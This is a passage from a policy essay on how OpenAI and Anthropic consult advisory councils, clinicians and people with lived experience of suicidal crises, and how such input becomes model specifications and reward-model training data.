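OpenAI announced an eight-member council in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists the original members as David Bickham, Mathilde Cerioli, Munmun De Choudhury, Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, Sara Johansen, David Mohr, Andrew Przybylski and Robert Ross. By June 2026, OpenAI's own list no longer included Johansen or Przybylski and contained no explanation.

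The six remaining members are specialists. Bickham studies how social media affects young people's mental health, and Cerioli studies how AI affects children's development. De Choudhury uses computational methods to study online technology and mental health. Dennis-Tiwary, a psychologist, creates digital games for mental health, and Mohr researches technology for preventing and treating depression and anxiety. Ross, a former paediatrician, led a large health foundation. Some of them may have been through a mental health crisis, but OpenAI doesn't say it chose any of them for that reason.

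OpenAI promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings with its council, on subjects including how its models should behave in sensitive situations. It did not mention pay, length of service or a right to publish advice. OpenAI wrote in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that the council would advise on product, research and policy decisions but that the company remained accountable for its choices, which makes the council's role consultation in Arnstein's terms.

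OpenAI credits some members with influencing its parental controls, which it consulted them about before the council formally existed. They helped decide which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager may be in distress, and their feedback affected the tone of those messages. OpenAI hasn't published the earlier drafts, so outsiders can't see how much the wording changed.

In October 2025, the same month the council was announced, OpenAI's chief executive announced an "adult mode" that would allow erotic content in ChatGPT. When OpenAI briefed the council on it in January 2026, the members unanimously objected, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent and that minors would gain access. OpenAI kept working on the feature, according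 to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

In March OpenAI shelved adult mode indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) counts the advisers among those who opposed it. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* mentions concerns from employees and investors, and an age-checking system that had misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. The council got the outcome it wanted, but OpenAI may have acted for reasons other than the council's. The public knows about the council's objection only because journalists found out.

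The council or its members still have some public role. Cerioli spoke at an OpenAI event about teenagers in October 2026, covered in *At OpenAI Forum, Discussion Focuses on Stronger Teen Safety Measures* (Langreo, 2026). But the council doesn't appear to have published any advice.

### The suicide prevention association and Anthropic

In December 2025, Anthropic announced that it had begun working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP). The association was bringing together clinicians, researchers and people with lived experience of coping with thoughts of suicide or self-harm to share guidance on how Claude should handle conversations about suicide. Anthropic expected to use the guidance in training Claude, designing the product and evaluating both.

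Because IASP convenes the group, Anthropic has less control over who advises it than if it had picked the members itself. But neither organisation appears to have published the group's size, how many members have lived experience, or what they have recommended. In its protocol for users at risk of suicide, Anthropic credits in-house experts and "various external partners" but doesn't say what each partner advised. It is unclear how much the group has changed Claude's replies, if at all.

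IASP also has a taskforce on AI with members from research, clinical practice, lived experience and policy. IASP's *Artificial Intelligence and Suicide Prevention* lists the taskforce's planned work, which includes a collection of evidence and guidance for governments and technology companies. It isn't clear whether the taskforce overlaps with the group that advises Anthropic.

IASP also organised a discussion at the World Health Assembly in Geneva where four young people spoke. They wanted to help design and govern digital services as partners, "not only as consultees", in the words of IASP's *Online Safety, AI and Suicide Prevention at WHA79*. Other speakers questioned what happens after a referral. Margaret Meagher of Crisis Text Line warned that AI tools send people to human services without coordinating with those services or paying for the extra work. Saisha M, from an Indian mental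 health organisation, pointed out that referral achieves little where there is no working health system. A board drawn only from rich countries could easily overlook this when discussing where an AI's reply should give a helpline number.

### The Partnership on AI workshop

Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft attended Partnership on AI's two-day workshop in March 2026, along with people who had been suicidal or harmed themselves and groups such as Mental Health America and Crisis Text Line. They discussed whether a chatbot should keep talking to someone in crisis and whether it should do more than provide a link to a crisis line, according to Partnership on AI's *When A Chatbot Becomes Your Therapist*.

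Saltz and Leibowicz report broad agreement that companies should not simply measure their own systems against their own rubrics. Participants wanted shared tests and a trusted third party that could store sensitive conversations for researchers to study. They also agreed strongly that future work should centre on affected users with lived experience, such as at-risk adolescents. Saltz and Leibowicz thank many of the organisations by name but don't record how many people took part because of their own experience, so readers can't judge how much influence those people had in the discussion.

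Partnership on AI promised a standing advisory group and three to five best practices, with detailed guidance for putting them into effect. In June it published *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, which sorts companies' current responses into six types and sets out unsolved problems, including how to hand someone over to human help if they would rather keep talking to the AI. This is a useful description of current practice, but it isn't the promised set of best practices. In August it was still the only item under Partnership on AI's *Mental Health* heading.

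### A call for co-design linked to the WHO

In January 2026 about 30 researchers, policymakers and advocates met online to draft guidelines on generative AI and mental health. Their hosts were the Delft Digital Ethics Centre, a Dutch university group that collaborates formally with the World Health Organization (WHO). TU Delft's *Towards Responsible AI for Mental Health & Well-being* (2026) gives three recommendations:

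1. Governments, health systems and industry should recognise the use of generative AI as a public mental health risk.
2. Developers and others should include effects on mental health when they assess and monitor AI products.
3. Developers should co-design AI mental health support so that it links people with therapists.

The third recommendation calls for co-design, and it covers general-purpose assistants that people use for support, even if the company never intended that use. However, the explanation that follows calls for "consultation" with mental health experts and people with lived experience. Co-design normally means making decisions together, which consultation doesn't require. A company could hold one focus group and reasonably say it had followed the explanation, though not the recommendation.

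The workshop's conclusions are not official WHO guidance. The organisers plan to use them in a roadmap for bodies such as the WHO. The roadmap could settle the difference by specifying which decisions people with lived experience should share in making.

### Who gets a seat

Critics object that boards favour people who have recovered and speak well. Members have to read documents, attend meetings and disagree politely with professionals, which someone in severe psychosis may be unable to do. A hospital patient who believes strangers are tracking her through her phone is also unlikely to apply.

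Board members who have recovered can remember holding a false belief during a crisis, but they now know it was false, so they can't fully stand in for someone who still believes it. A board can compensate by asking researchers to interview people on wards and by checking who is missing from the results. It can also make joining easier by keeping papers short, accepting written comments from people who dislike meetings, and letting members bring a friend or advocate. The board then helps interpret what people in crisis want without having to speak for all of them.

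A board can also be too small to represent the range of views. If it has one member with an eating disorder, the company may take that person's view as the view of everyone with anorexia, bulimia or binge eating. Among Varadarajan and colleagues' participants, about a fifth ranked an immediate connection to a human first and a quarter ranked it last. If a company drew members at random from such a group, a board of 12 would have about a 92% chance of including both views, compared with about 25% for a board of three.

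An advisory board can discover that people disagree and work out why. But even a board of 12 is far too small to estimate how common each view is, and real boards aren't random samples. A company should then use a survey to estimate that, and recruit separate groups for conditions as different as psychosis and anorexia.

### Who chooses the critics

A company that appoints its own advisers can choose agreeable ones and replace the others. This is close to what Arnstein meant by placation. Advisers chosen this way can still object, as OpenAI's council did when it unanimously opposed a product that the chief executive had announced. But its members had no public way to press their objection, and OpenAI decides who remains on the council.

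An outside body can appoint the board, as IASP does for the group advising Anthropic. Other organisations work independently of the companies. The National Alliance on Mental Illness (NAMI, 2025), for example, promised to bring "the voice of lived experience" to its own project on how AI tools respond to people who need help. An outside group can criticise freely but usually can't see unreleased models or failure rates. Developers would probably learn most from a board that someone else appoints but that has access to this information.

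Confidentiality makes all these arrangements hard to judge, as it did with the Partnership on AI workshop. Some of it is justified. It protects members' privacy and ordinary commercial secrets, and a full account of how an assistant's safeguards fail could help someone get round them. But a company could still publish a piece of advice without the adviser's name, and say what it did in response.

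### A record of advice and action

The table shows what an entry in such a record might look like, using an invented company and board.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Who advised, without names | Twelve members, seven of whom have been suicidal and three of whom have had psychosis |
| What they saw | Thirty draft replies and the failure rates from the last test |
| The company's plan before the meeting | Show the helpline number first |
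| The board's advice | Acknowledge the person first, with the number in the same reply |
| Disagreement | Nine in favour, three wanted the number first |
| The company's decision and reason | Accepted for typed conversations, but not for voice, where users may hang up before hearing the number |
| What changed | The written rule and the examples used in training, with the date of each change |
| Later check | Share of test replies that follow the rule, and the board's opinion of a sample |

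Companies should also record the advice they reject, since a list of only accepted suggestions would make any board look influential. Each entry would need a deadline for the company's response, perhaps six months after the meeting, so that the company can't leave an awkward question open indefinitely.

The company's plan before the meeting is the least obvious item and probably the most important. Without it, a company could accept only the advice that matched what it already intended to do, and the record would still suggest that the board had influenced its decisions. If staff write down their plan first, anyone reading the record can count how often the board changed it.

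## Turning what people said into written rules for a model

When a company accepts a board's advice, someone has to write it into the model specification, in wording that will cover millions of conversations the board never discussed. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish their specifications, which already contain rules that apply to users in crisis.

### OpenAI's rules on mental health

The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) extended the rule against encouraging self-harm to cover delusions and mania. OpenAI has revised the document several times since, most recently on 29 October 2026, so some of the wording described here may have changed. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the latest version with an older one and found them "philosophically and practically similar".

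Every rule has a level of authority. Nobody can override a root rule, but users and developers can override a user-level default by explicitly asking for something else. The rule on self-harm, delusions and mania is a root rule. It requires the model to always advise a user in imminent danger to get immediate help, and to respond in the same supportive way to people who only hint, for instance by writing that everyone might be better off if they went away.

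Under a user-level default, the model should start by acknowledging how the user feels, avoid judging or diagnosing them, and offer crisis resources "when appropriate". It should never change the subject or end the conversation, which is nearly the opposite of Google's policy for high-risk messages to Gemini.

One of OpenAI's sample exchanges covers when to show a helpline. A user in the United States writes that they have let everyone down and might kill themselves. The approved reply sympathises, suggests talking to someone they trust, and then gives a number to call and another to text. It asks the user no questions. OpenAI rejects a reply that opens with "I am not a therapist" and goes straight to the hotline. The order of the approved reply is close to the one that Varadarajan and colleagues' participants ranked first, but OpenAI wrote it before their survey, so the match is a sign of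 agreement rather than influence.

For delusions, the right reply depends on whether the user is distressed. If someone calmly writes that newscasters can read their thoughts, the model should gently invite them to think of times when this didn't happen. If they add that this is causing them stress, the model should suggest talking to a clinician or someone they trust, and give a crisis line to contact if they feel unsafe. In the approved reply to the calm user, the model begins by saying that the user has noticed "a strong link" between their thoughts and the broadcasts. Someone with a firm delusion might read that as agreement, and people who have had psychosis could tell OpenAI whether they would have read it that way.

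The example on eating disorders has a more obvious problem. A user who hates their body asks how to starve without others noticing. The approved reply calls the feelings valid, warns that starvation is unhealthy, and offers "alternative ways to get to what you want". Someone with anorexia may want to get thinner, so the offer could sound like help losing weight. The reply also doesn't mention anyone who could help the user.

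Another root rule, on reliance, forbids the model from engaging in any relationship that weakens a user's capacity or desire for human relationships. If a user is thinking of dropping all their friends, for example, the model should acknowledge the frustration and ask whether they have told their friends how they feel.

### Claude's constitution

OpenAI wrote its Spec mainly for people to read, while Anthropic wrote *Claude's constitution*, published in January 2026, primarily for Claude. The constitution consists mostly of principles and the reasons for them, and has no sample exchanges about delusions or eating disorders.

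Claude should point users to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk, whatever a business that builds on Claude tells it to do. Users can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, if there are no signs of risk. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while helping them find other support. Claude's constitution treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. This test is hard to apply to someone whose judgement the crisis has altered.

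The guidance in Anthropic's constitution most relevant to delusions is about honesty. Claude should basically never lie, even to be kind, so it shouldn't tell a woman that strangers are tracking her phone when it has no evidence of this. The constitution largely leaves Claude to judge how to put that to a frightened person. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that Anthropic gives Claude supplementary instructions on sensitive subjects such as medical advice, so more detailed rules on mental health may exist outside the constitution.

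### How the texts reach the model

The Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI wants but not how to train a model to produce it. For sensitive conversations, OpenAI also writes detailed guides that describe good and bad replies, which it calls taxonomies. It uses them to teach the model and to measure the results, and outside experts review its definitions. A participant's wish could therefore be added to the Spec but have little effect if nobody changed the taxonomy.

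OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why models don't fully follow the spec. The company usually writes the spec up to three months ahead of what its models do. Training can't cover every situation, and a model may give the right replies in training for the wrong reasons. For example, a model might learn to acknowledge users who write that they feel sad, but fail to acknowledge someone who mentions suicide in a flat, practical tone.

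Anthropic uses Claude's constitution at several stages of training. Claude generates some of the training material from it, including relevant conversations, replies that fit the text and rankings of possible replies. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* argues that explaining the company's reasons makes training more likely to produce good values. If this is right, researchers should record why participants want something as carefully as what they want. A reason such as "some people fear that a helpline will send the police" might help a model in many more conversations than the instruction "acknowledge first" would.

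Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and a group from across the company approves the final version. Proposals come from public feedback, problems found in testing, changes in policy and new products. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI put the text in the public domain and said it planned to publish new versions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Outsiders can compare versions line by line, but usually can't see who asked for a change. Anthropic also expects to revise its constitution, and promises to report where Claude's behaviour departs from it.

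### Who the companies consulted

The table lists the people the companies credit for four recent changes.

| Date | Change | People credited |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Clarifications to OpenAI's Spec, some of them after a public survey | Members of the public |
| October 2025 | OpenAI's additions on delusions, mania, indirect signs of suicide risk and real-world ties | Mental health clinicians |
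| December 2025 | OpenAI's principles for users under 18 | Outside experts, including the American Psychological Association |
| January 2026 | Anthropic's new constitution | Outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy |

None of these changes is credited to people with lived experience. Some of these people may have influenced the texts anyway, as clinicians who had been through a crisis or as users who sent feedback. No line of the constitution has been publicly linked to the suicide prevention association's group that advises Anthropic.

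The omission matters most in the under-18 principles. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) commits the company to putting teenagers' safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the model should refuse to help teenagers conceal harm, and should encourage them to involve parents, guardians or other trusted adults and professionals. The psychological association reviewed an early draft of the principles, but OpenAI doesn't mention asking teenagers who had hidden an eating disorder or suicidal thoughts from their parents.

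They could have explained what they were afraid would happen if their parents found out. For a teenager whose crisis is about a violent father, "tell a parent" is dangerous advice. The wording does allow the model to suggest another adult, but the model has to find out that one is needed, which is a reason to ask a question before suggesting anyone.

In August 2026, OpenAI added further guidance on teenagers' relationships with its model and, on the same day, launched a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically moves users to this version if its system estimates that they are under 18. If the estimate is wrong, an adult in crisis could get replies meant for teenagers.

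### Asking a thousand members of the public

The nearest precedents for putting users' wishes into a specification are two exercises with the general public. In one, Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults in 2023 what rules an AI should follow. Participants voted on short statements on the website Polis and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

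Software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. Anthropic kept statements that both groups tended to support and left out statements that divided them, such as those about whether an AI should put the common good above individual rights. It also removed duplicates and hateful or off-topic statements. It then merged similar ideas and rewrote them as instructions beginning "Choose the response that".

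About half the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The company trained one model on each text. The models performed about equally well in language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's rules showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. In 2024 Anthropic added one of the public's principles to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Under that principle, responses should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. The 2026 constitution replaced the old list of principles, so it is hard to tell what influence that one still has.

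OpenAI's collective alignment survey, published in August 2025, also involved about 1,000 people from several countries. They ranked four possible replies to each contentious prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI had a model rank the same replies according to the Spec, and looked at where the two rankings differed. Participants mostly agreed with the Spec. OpenAI changed the Spec in response to some of the disagreements and published its reasons for declining or postponing other changes. For example, it refused to allow political content tailored to individuals because of the risk of mass targeting.

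Very few people in crisis can have taken part in either exercise. If participants resembled ChatGPT's users, only one or two in a sample of 1,000 would have shown explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. There would have been about a 50% chance that the sample included anyone with signs of psychosis or mania, and people that ill seldom fill in surveys.

Both exercises almost certainly included people who had been in crisis. In US government surveys, about 5% of adults report having had serious thoughts of suicide in the past year, which would be about 50 of Anthropic's participants. But neither exercise reported their answers separately, and 50 people are too few to decide a vote among 1,000. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, people closer to a crisis wanted less escalation than others. A public vote on when to show a helpline would therefore mostly reflect the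 wishes of people who have never needed one.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI is again inviting disagreement, this time with the balance struck in its latest Spec. An open invitation mainly reaches people who already know the document exists. To hear from people who have experienced a mental health crisis, a company would have to recruit them separately, show them replies to users in crisis and report their answers apart from other feedback.

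### From a sentence to a test example

Suppose a woman who has been suicidal tells an interviewer, "Don't just throw a number at me. Ask me what happened." The last time she called a helpline, the police came to her door. The table traces this invented quote through four steps.

| Step | Result | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Her sentence | "Don't just throw a number at me. Ask me what happened." | Her tone, and the visit from the police unless the interviewer asks why she feels this way |
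| The value behind it | People want someone to listen before sending them elsewhere | The word "just", which suggests that she would accept a number along with a question |
| A conditional rule | If a user mentions suicidal thoughts and shows no sign of immediate danger, acknowledge what they wrote, ask one question about it and give a crisis line in the same reply. If the danger seems immediate, give the crisis line first. | Her reason for disliking the number, and the users whose danger the model misjudges |
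| A test example | A user writes that they are thinking about suicide again and don't know why they are telling a chatbot. The reply should respond to "again", ask what has happened and include the number. | Hints, other languages, long conversations, and whether the question is a kind one |

The second step is the easiest to get wrong. Her sentence could also mean that she wants control over who gets involved. In that case, the rule should require the model to warn her if a service might send the police, and to offer a different service if it can. Listening to her first and then giving the same number would not address her fear. The person drafting the rule can find out what she meant by showing her the draft and asking. The Spec already allows commentary that isn't an instruction to the model, so the company could keep her reason next to the rule.

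OpenAI prefers examples close to the point where a reply stops being acceptable, though Mowshowitz complains that the answers to many of its new ones are too obvious to help with hard cases. In the test example, a cold bad reply that gives only a number would be too easy to reject. A warm one that asks three good questions and leaves out the number would be more useful, because it does what the woman literally asked for but breaks the rule.

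Suppose a man who has also been suicidal tells the interviewer, "Give me the number straight away. If it starts asking me things, I'll talk myself out of calling." The value behind his request is reaching people while they are still willing to call. He and the woman might well agree with each other's values, but their rules conflict, because his requires giving the number first and asking no questions, and hers requires a question.

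A banner above the reply solves part of this, because he sees the number at once and the reply can still open with an acknowledgement for her. It doesn't settle whether the model should ask what happened. The model could instead write that she can say what happened if she wants to, which is easier for him to ignore. But this is weaker than the question she asked for, and it may still distract him. No wording fully suits both of them, so the developer has to decide whether one rule should cover them both.

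### A rule, a default or a list of factors

A general rule might require the model to acknowledge every suicidal user and give a crisis line number in the same reply. This rule protects people who can't explain what they need during a crisis. It is also easy to test, and participants can point to it if the model breaks it. But a model that follows it will give the man the wrong reply every time.

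With a default, the man could tell the assistant once, while he is well, that he wants the number first. Hints in the conversation can override a guideline, OpenAI's lowest level of rule, but only an explicit request can override a user-level default. A user-level default is safer here because a model following a guideline might conclude from a few irritable messages that someone doesn't want a number, when the irritability is itself a sign that they are getting worse.

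The third option is to give the model a list of factors to weigh:

- how severe and recent the person's symptoms or risk are
- whether they have already seen a number in this conversation
- whether they have explained why they won't call
- whether someone is with them
- whether they are under 18

This could help with cases no rule anticipated, such as a user who has just hung up on a helpline. The companies seem to be moving in this direction. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* stresses good judgement where instructions don't explicitly cover a situation. However, the model may weigh the factors differently from one night to the next and give the same person different replies. It would also have to judge how much danger someone is in, which even specialists can't do reliably.

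The three forms work best for different parts of the reply. A fixed rule can guarantee that someone at risk sees some route to human help. A default can set the order of the reply, and the factors can guide the wording and which question to ask. Both companies already do something like this. OpenAI puts advice to seek immediate help in a root rule and the manner of the reply in a default, while Anthropic lets users turn off suggestions of professional help only if there are no signs of risk.

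### When a developer should refuse

Developers should not turn every request into a rule. The woman on the ward who believes that strangers track her through her phone might ask for an assistant that believes her. But the model has no evidence that she is right, and agreeing could strengthen the belief and lead her to confront a stranger or leave hospital. The rule would also apply to other people with delusions, and Varadarajan and colleagues' survey suggests that many of them may later wish the assistant hadn't agreed with them.

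The developer can still accept part of what she wants. She may mainly want the assistant not to dismiss her, and OpenAI's rule allows for this by having the model affirm a user's emotions without affirming the belief. The developer also shouldn't turn the refusal into a rule that the model must deny whatever sounds delusional, because some of it may be true. No aircraft can steal a person's thoughts, but abusive partners do track people through their phones. The model should avoid confirming what it can't know, and it can take her fear seriously either way.

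Refusing someone who asks never to see a helpline number is harder to justify, because the request doesn't depend on a false belief and the person may have had a bad experience with a helpline. In a passage from the latest Spec quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. The model may mention what the user might think later, but it must not treat that prediction as a decision the user has already made. OpenAI therefore can't defend showing the number merely by predicting that the person will be grateful.

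The developer can argue from harm instead. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises minimising harm as respecting firm safety boundaries and taking account of foreseeable consequences. Some of the people who ask never to see a crisis line number may die without one, while the others only have to put up with seeing something they dislike. This argument is reasonable, but nobody has counted either group. The developer should admit it is making a judgement, and make the number less of an annoyance by showing it less prominently or offering a different service.

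OpenAI has committed to publishing the important rules and reasons behind its models' behaviour, and Mowshowitz found that commitment unchanged in the latest version. People who took the time to talk about their crises deserve a more specific answer than the published text gives. The developer should tell them which part of their request it accepted, what harm it expects from the rest, how strong the evidence is and what would change its mind. Citing "safety reasons" isn't enough, and if the company's clinicians disagreed with the request, it should explain why.

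Participants also need a chance to reply, because the company may have refused something they didn't ask for. The woman on the ward might answer that she wanted the chatbot to stop telling her to breathe slowly and to ask whether she felt safe where she was, and that she never needed it to agree about her phone.

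## Turning ratings into reward data

A developer could write everything the woman on the ward asked for into the specification and still train a model that produces advice to breathe slowly, because the people who rated the training replies liked that advice. The result depends on who the raters are and how the developer combines their ratings.

### Who rates the replies now

The 170 clinicians who helped OpenAI in 2025 came from a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. Psychiatrists and psychologists in this group reviewed more than 1,800 replies to people in serious difficulty and found 39–52% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI hasn't said whether it trained a reward model on these ratings or used them only to measure results.

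The clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. Those figures overstate how closely their judgments matched, because two people who label replies at random will often agree. If half the replies are desirable, chance gives 50% agreement, and 74%, the middle of the range, is about halfway from there to perfect. If four in five are desirable, chance gives 68%, only six points lower than 74%. OpenAI calls the agreement "fair" and doesn't report how common each label was.

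Anthropic rewards Claude during training for appropriate replies about suicide and self-harm. It determines what is appropriate using human preference data, which it describes as feedback from real people about how Claude should act, and data it generates from its own ideas about Claude's character. In-house experts advise on what Claude should and shouldn't do in sensitive conversations. Anthropic doesn't describe the people who gave the feedback, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of them, if any, have been through a crisis.

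Later projects have also relied on clinicians, although they test models rather than supply training data. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) credits more than 80 licensed mental health experts. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of how chatbots answer teenagers, researchers received over 100 applications from clinicians, interviewed 19 and hired seven after a paid trial. Five more clinicians joined from earlier collaborations. A company could recruit people with lived experience just as carefully.

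The closest thing to such a group is at the National Alliance on Mental Illness (NAMI), which is building a public benchmark. According to NAMI's *FAQ* (2025), peers and family members will help write the test scenarios, decide what counts as safe and supportive, and review AI replies. Developers would still have to choose to train on what they learn from the results.

Some rating projects exclude people with current mental health symptoms. In *Roleplaying with Structure* (2025), experts had to complete a depression questionnaire before comparing replies. Anyone who scored 5 or more out of 27, the usual threshold for mild symptoms, had to stop until they felt better. This rule protects raters from distress, but it would exclude almost everyone with current depression.

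### How a reward model adds up raters' choices

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Paul Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017 to train AI systems on human preferences, and language model developers later took up their method. The model gives each reply a score, r, and predicts how often raters will choose reply A over reply B:

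P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The model's prediction depends only on the gap between the scores. If the gap is zero, the model predicts an even split, and if it is 1, the model predicts that 73% of raters will choose A. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices as well as possible. For a single pair of replies, the best fit is exact, so if a share p of raters choose A, the gap is ln(p / (1 − p)).

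Suppose raters compare two replies to someone who has disclosed suicidal thoughts. One acknowledges what the person wrote before giving a helpline number, and the other gives the number first. In this invented example, raters who have been suicidal choose the reply that acknowledges first 70% of the time, and other raters choose it 30% of the time.

| Who rates the pair | Share choosing "acknowledge first" | Learned gap in favour of "acknowledge first" |
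|---|---|---|
| Only people who have not been suicidal | 30% | −0.85 |
| A pool in which 2% have been suicidal | 30.8% | −0.81 |
| A pool in which 10% have been suicidal | 34% | −0.66 |
| Only people who have been suicidal | 70% | +0.85 |

Adding the 2% barely changes the gap. In this example, people who have been suicidal would have to make up more than half of the pool before the model scored their preferred reply higher. Hiring more raters from the same population would only make the estimate of −0.81 more precise.

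Training the assistant then exaggerates the majority's preference. In the standard method, the developer rewards the assistant for high scores and penalises it for drifting from its earlier behaviour. If the assistant used to give the two replies equally often, the odds of "acknowledge first" after training are exp(gap / β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 1, the assistant would acknowledge first 30.8% of the time, which matches the share of raters who preferred that reply. With β at 0.1, a common setting in published work, it would acknowledge first in about one of every 3,300 replies.

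The developer could instead send crisis prompts only to raters who have been suicidal. The gap would then be +0.85, and with the same penalty the assistant would acknowledge first almost every time. This is easy to arrange, since the developer already decides who sees which prompts. It also doesn't take many raters. If 70 out of 100 chose "acknowledge first", the true share in the group they came from would plausibly be between 60% and 78%. If 14 out of 20 did, the true share could be just under half.

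But the 30% of this group who wanted the number first would lose out, just as the minority did before. A single reward model also learns from everyone else's ratings of recipes, emails and code. If those raters like short replies, the model may score a short reply to a suicidal user too highly.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Raters still disagree when all of them are experts. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies from four AI models to invented mental health messages. The psychiatrists practised with the rating scales together for 90 minutes, then separately scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm.

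The researchers measured reliability as roughly the share of variation in the scores that comes from differences between the replies. Values below 0.40 count as poor. The results ranged from 0.09 for boundaries (how clearly a reply stated the AI's limits) to 0.30 for active listening.

The psychiatrists also disagreed more about some kinds of reply than others. The figures below show how far, on average, a rating was from the mean of the three ratings.

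| What a bad reply might do | Average distance from the mean, in points |
|---|---|
| Reinforce hallucinations | 0.602 |
| Support suicidal thoughts | 0.598 |
| Support self-harm | 0.566 |
| Go along with delusions | 0.564 |
| Reinforce hopelessness | 0.495 |
| Reinforce a distorted body image | 0.469 |
| Punish behaviour related to ADHD | 0.461 |

Jafari and colleagues stress that suicide and self-harm caused the most disagreement, but their figures show slightly more disagreement about hallucinations. The top and bottom rows differ by less than a seventh of a point, so the figures don't show that psychiatrists largely agree about eating disorders.

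In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different approach. Expert A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and gave fairly high scores to replies that couldn't. Expert B worried that a safe but cold reply would make a person close the chat and not try again. This is also the main complaint about bare helpline messages. Expert C thought a reply that suits one culture might be wrong for another, and wanted the AI to say explicitly that it was not a professional. Few replies did, so Expert C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries. Expert A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

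Jafari and colleagues argue from this that the disagreement reflects different clinical philosophies and can't be treated as noise. Random mistakes cancel out, so the average gets closer to the truth. But if one psychiatrist rates a reply 4 because it refers the user to a doctor, and another rates it 2 because it doesn't mention being an AI, the average of 3 represents neither view. More discussion wouldn't necessarily help, since one of them would have to give up a reasonable position.

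This account is convincing for boundaries, where the scores and interviews agree closely, but less convincing in general. Each philosophy had only one representative, so nobody can separate it from that person's habits. The psychiatrists also rated each reply only once, so we don't know how often they would have changed their ratings a week later.

The experts' agreement may also look worse here than it would in a reward model's training data. Suppose Expert A gives two replies 5 and 4, and Expert C gives them 3 and 2. Their scores differ, but they prefer the same reply, and a model trained on comparisons would learn only that preference. The reliability statistic counts this difference in strictness as disagreement. Expert A scored about half a point higher than Expert C on average, so asking the three experts to choose between replies might have produced more agreement. The study didn't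 test this.

### What a detailed scoring guide changes

Clinicians can agree much more than the three psychiatrists did. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 90 conversations between chatbots and simulated users, with three clinicians rating each one. They used a 30-item form based on VERA-MH, a scoring guide for how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Their agreement corrected for chance was 0.77, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.15 on the closest equivalent measure for the psychiatrists.

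Agreement was low in an earlier round with 15 clinicians. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that pairs of clinicians gave the same rating 48% of the time for how well the chatbot detected risk, and only 36% for whether it took appropriate action. The later clinicians had a revised guide, more training and ongoing feedback. They also all worked for Spring Health, the company behind VERA-MH, which may have made them more alike.

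The guide produces agreement partly by settling disputed questions in advance. It classes a chatbot as potentially harmful if the chatbot sees signs of suicide risk and never clarifies them with the user, or if it fails to give crisis resources when they are needed. A clinician who thinks a crisis line number alone is enough, or who would leave the number out, can't give the top rating to a conversation handled that way. The clinicians may have agreed about what the guide required without agreeing about what is best.

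Even so, the clinicians disagreed 34% of the time about how well chatbots guided users to human care. When they disagreed about any part of the guide, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale.

When raters follow a guide, people with lived experience can influence the important decisions mainly while it is being written. Bentley and colleagues took comments on VERA-MH from people who had experienced mental health problems or suicidal thoughts, as well as from researchers, clinicians and AI developers. Someone who persuades the team to change one line of the guide may affect more ratings than they could give themselves. Once the guide is finished, a rater who follows it has little room to report that a reply felt wrong for a reason nobody anticipated.

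### Would people with lived experience choose differently?

No study seems to have given the same crisis replies to clinicians and to people who have been in a crisis, and compared their choices. The 70% and 30% in the example could therefore be too far apart, or even reversed.

The nearest comparison is between users and therapists. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) showed 150 users and 23 licensed therapists answers that therapists, ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama had given to real patients' questions. Both groups rated the AI answers as clearer, more respectful and more supportive, but still preferred support from a human therapist. This agreement is a reason to doubt that users and therapists always want different things. But users in general are a different group from people who have been in a crisis, and a patient's written question to a therapist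 is rarely as urgent as a disclosure of suicidal thoughts.

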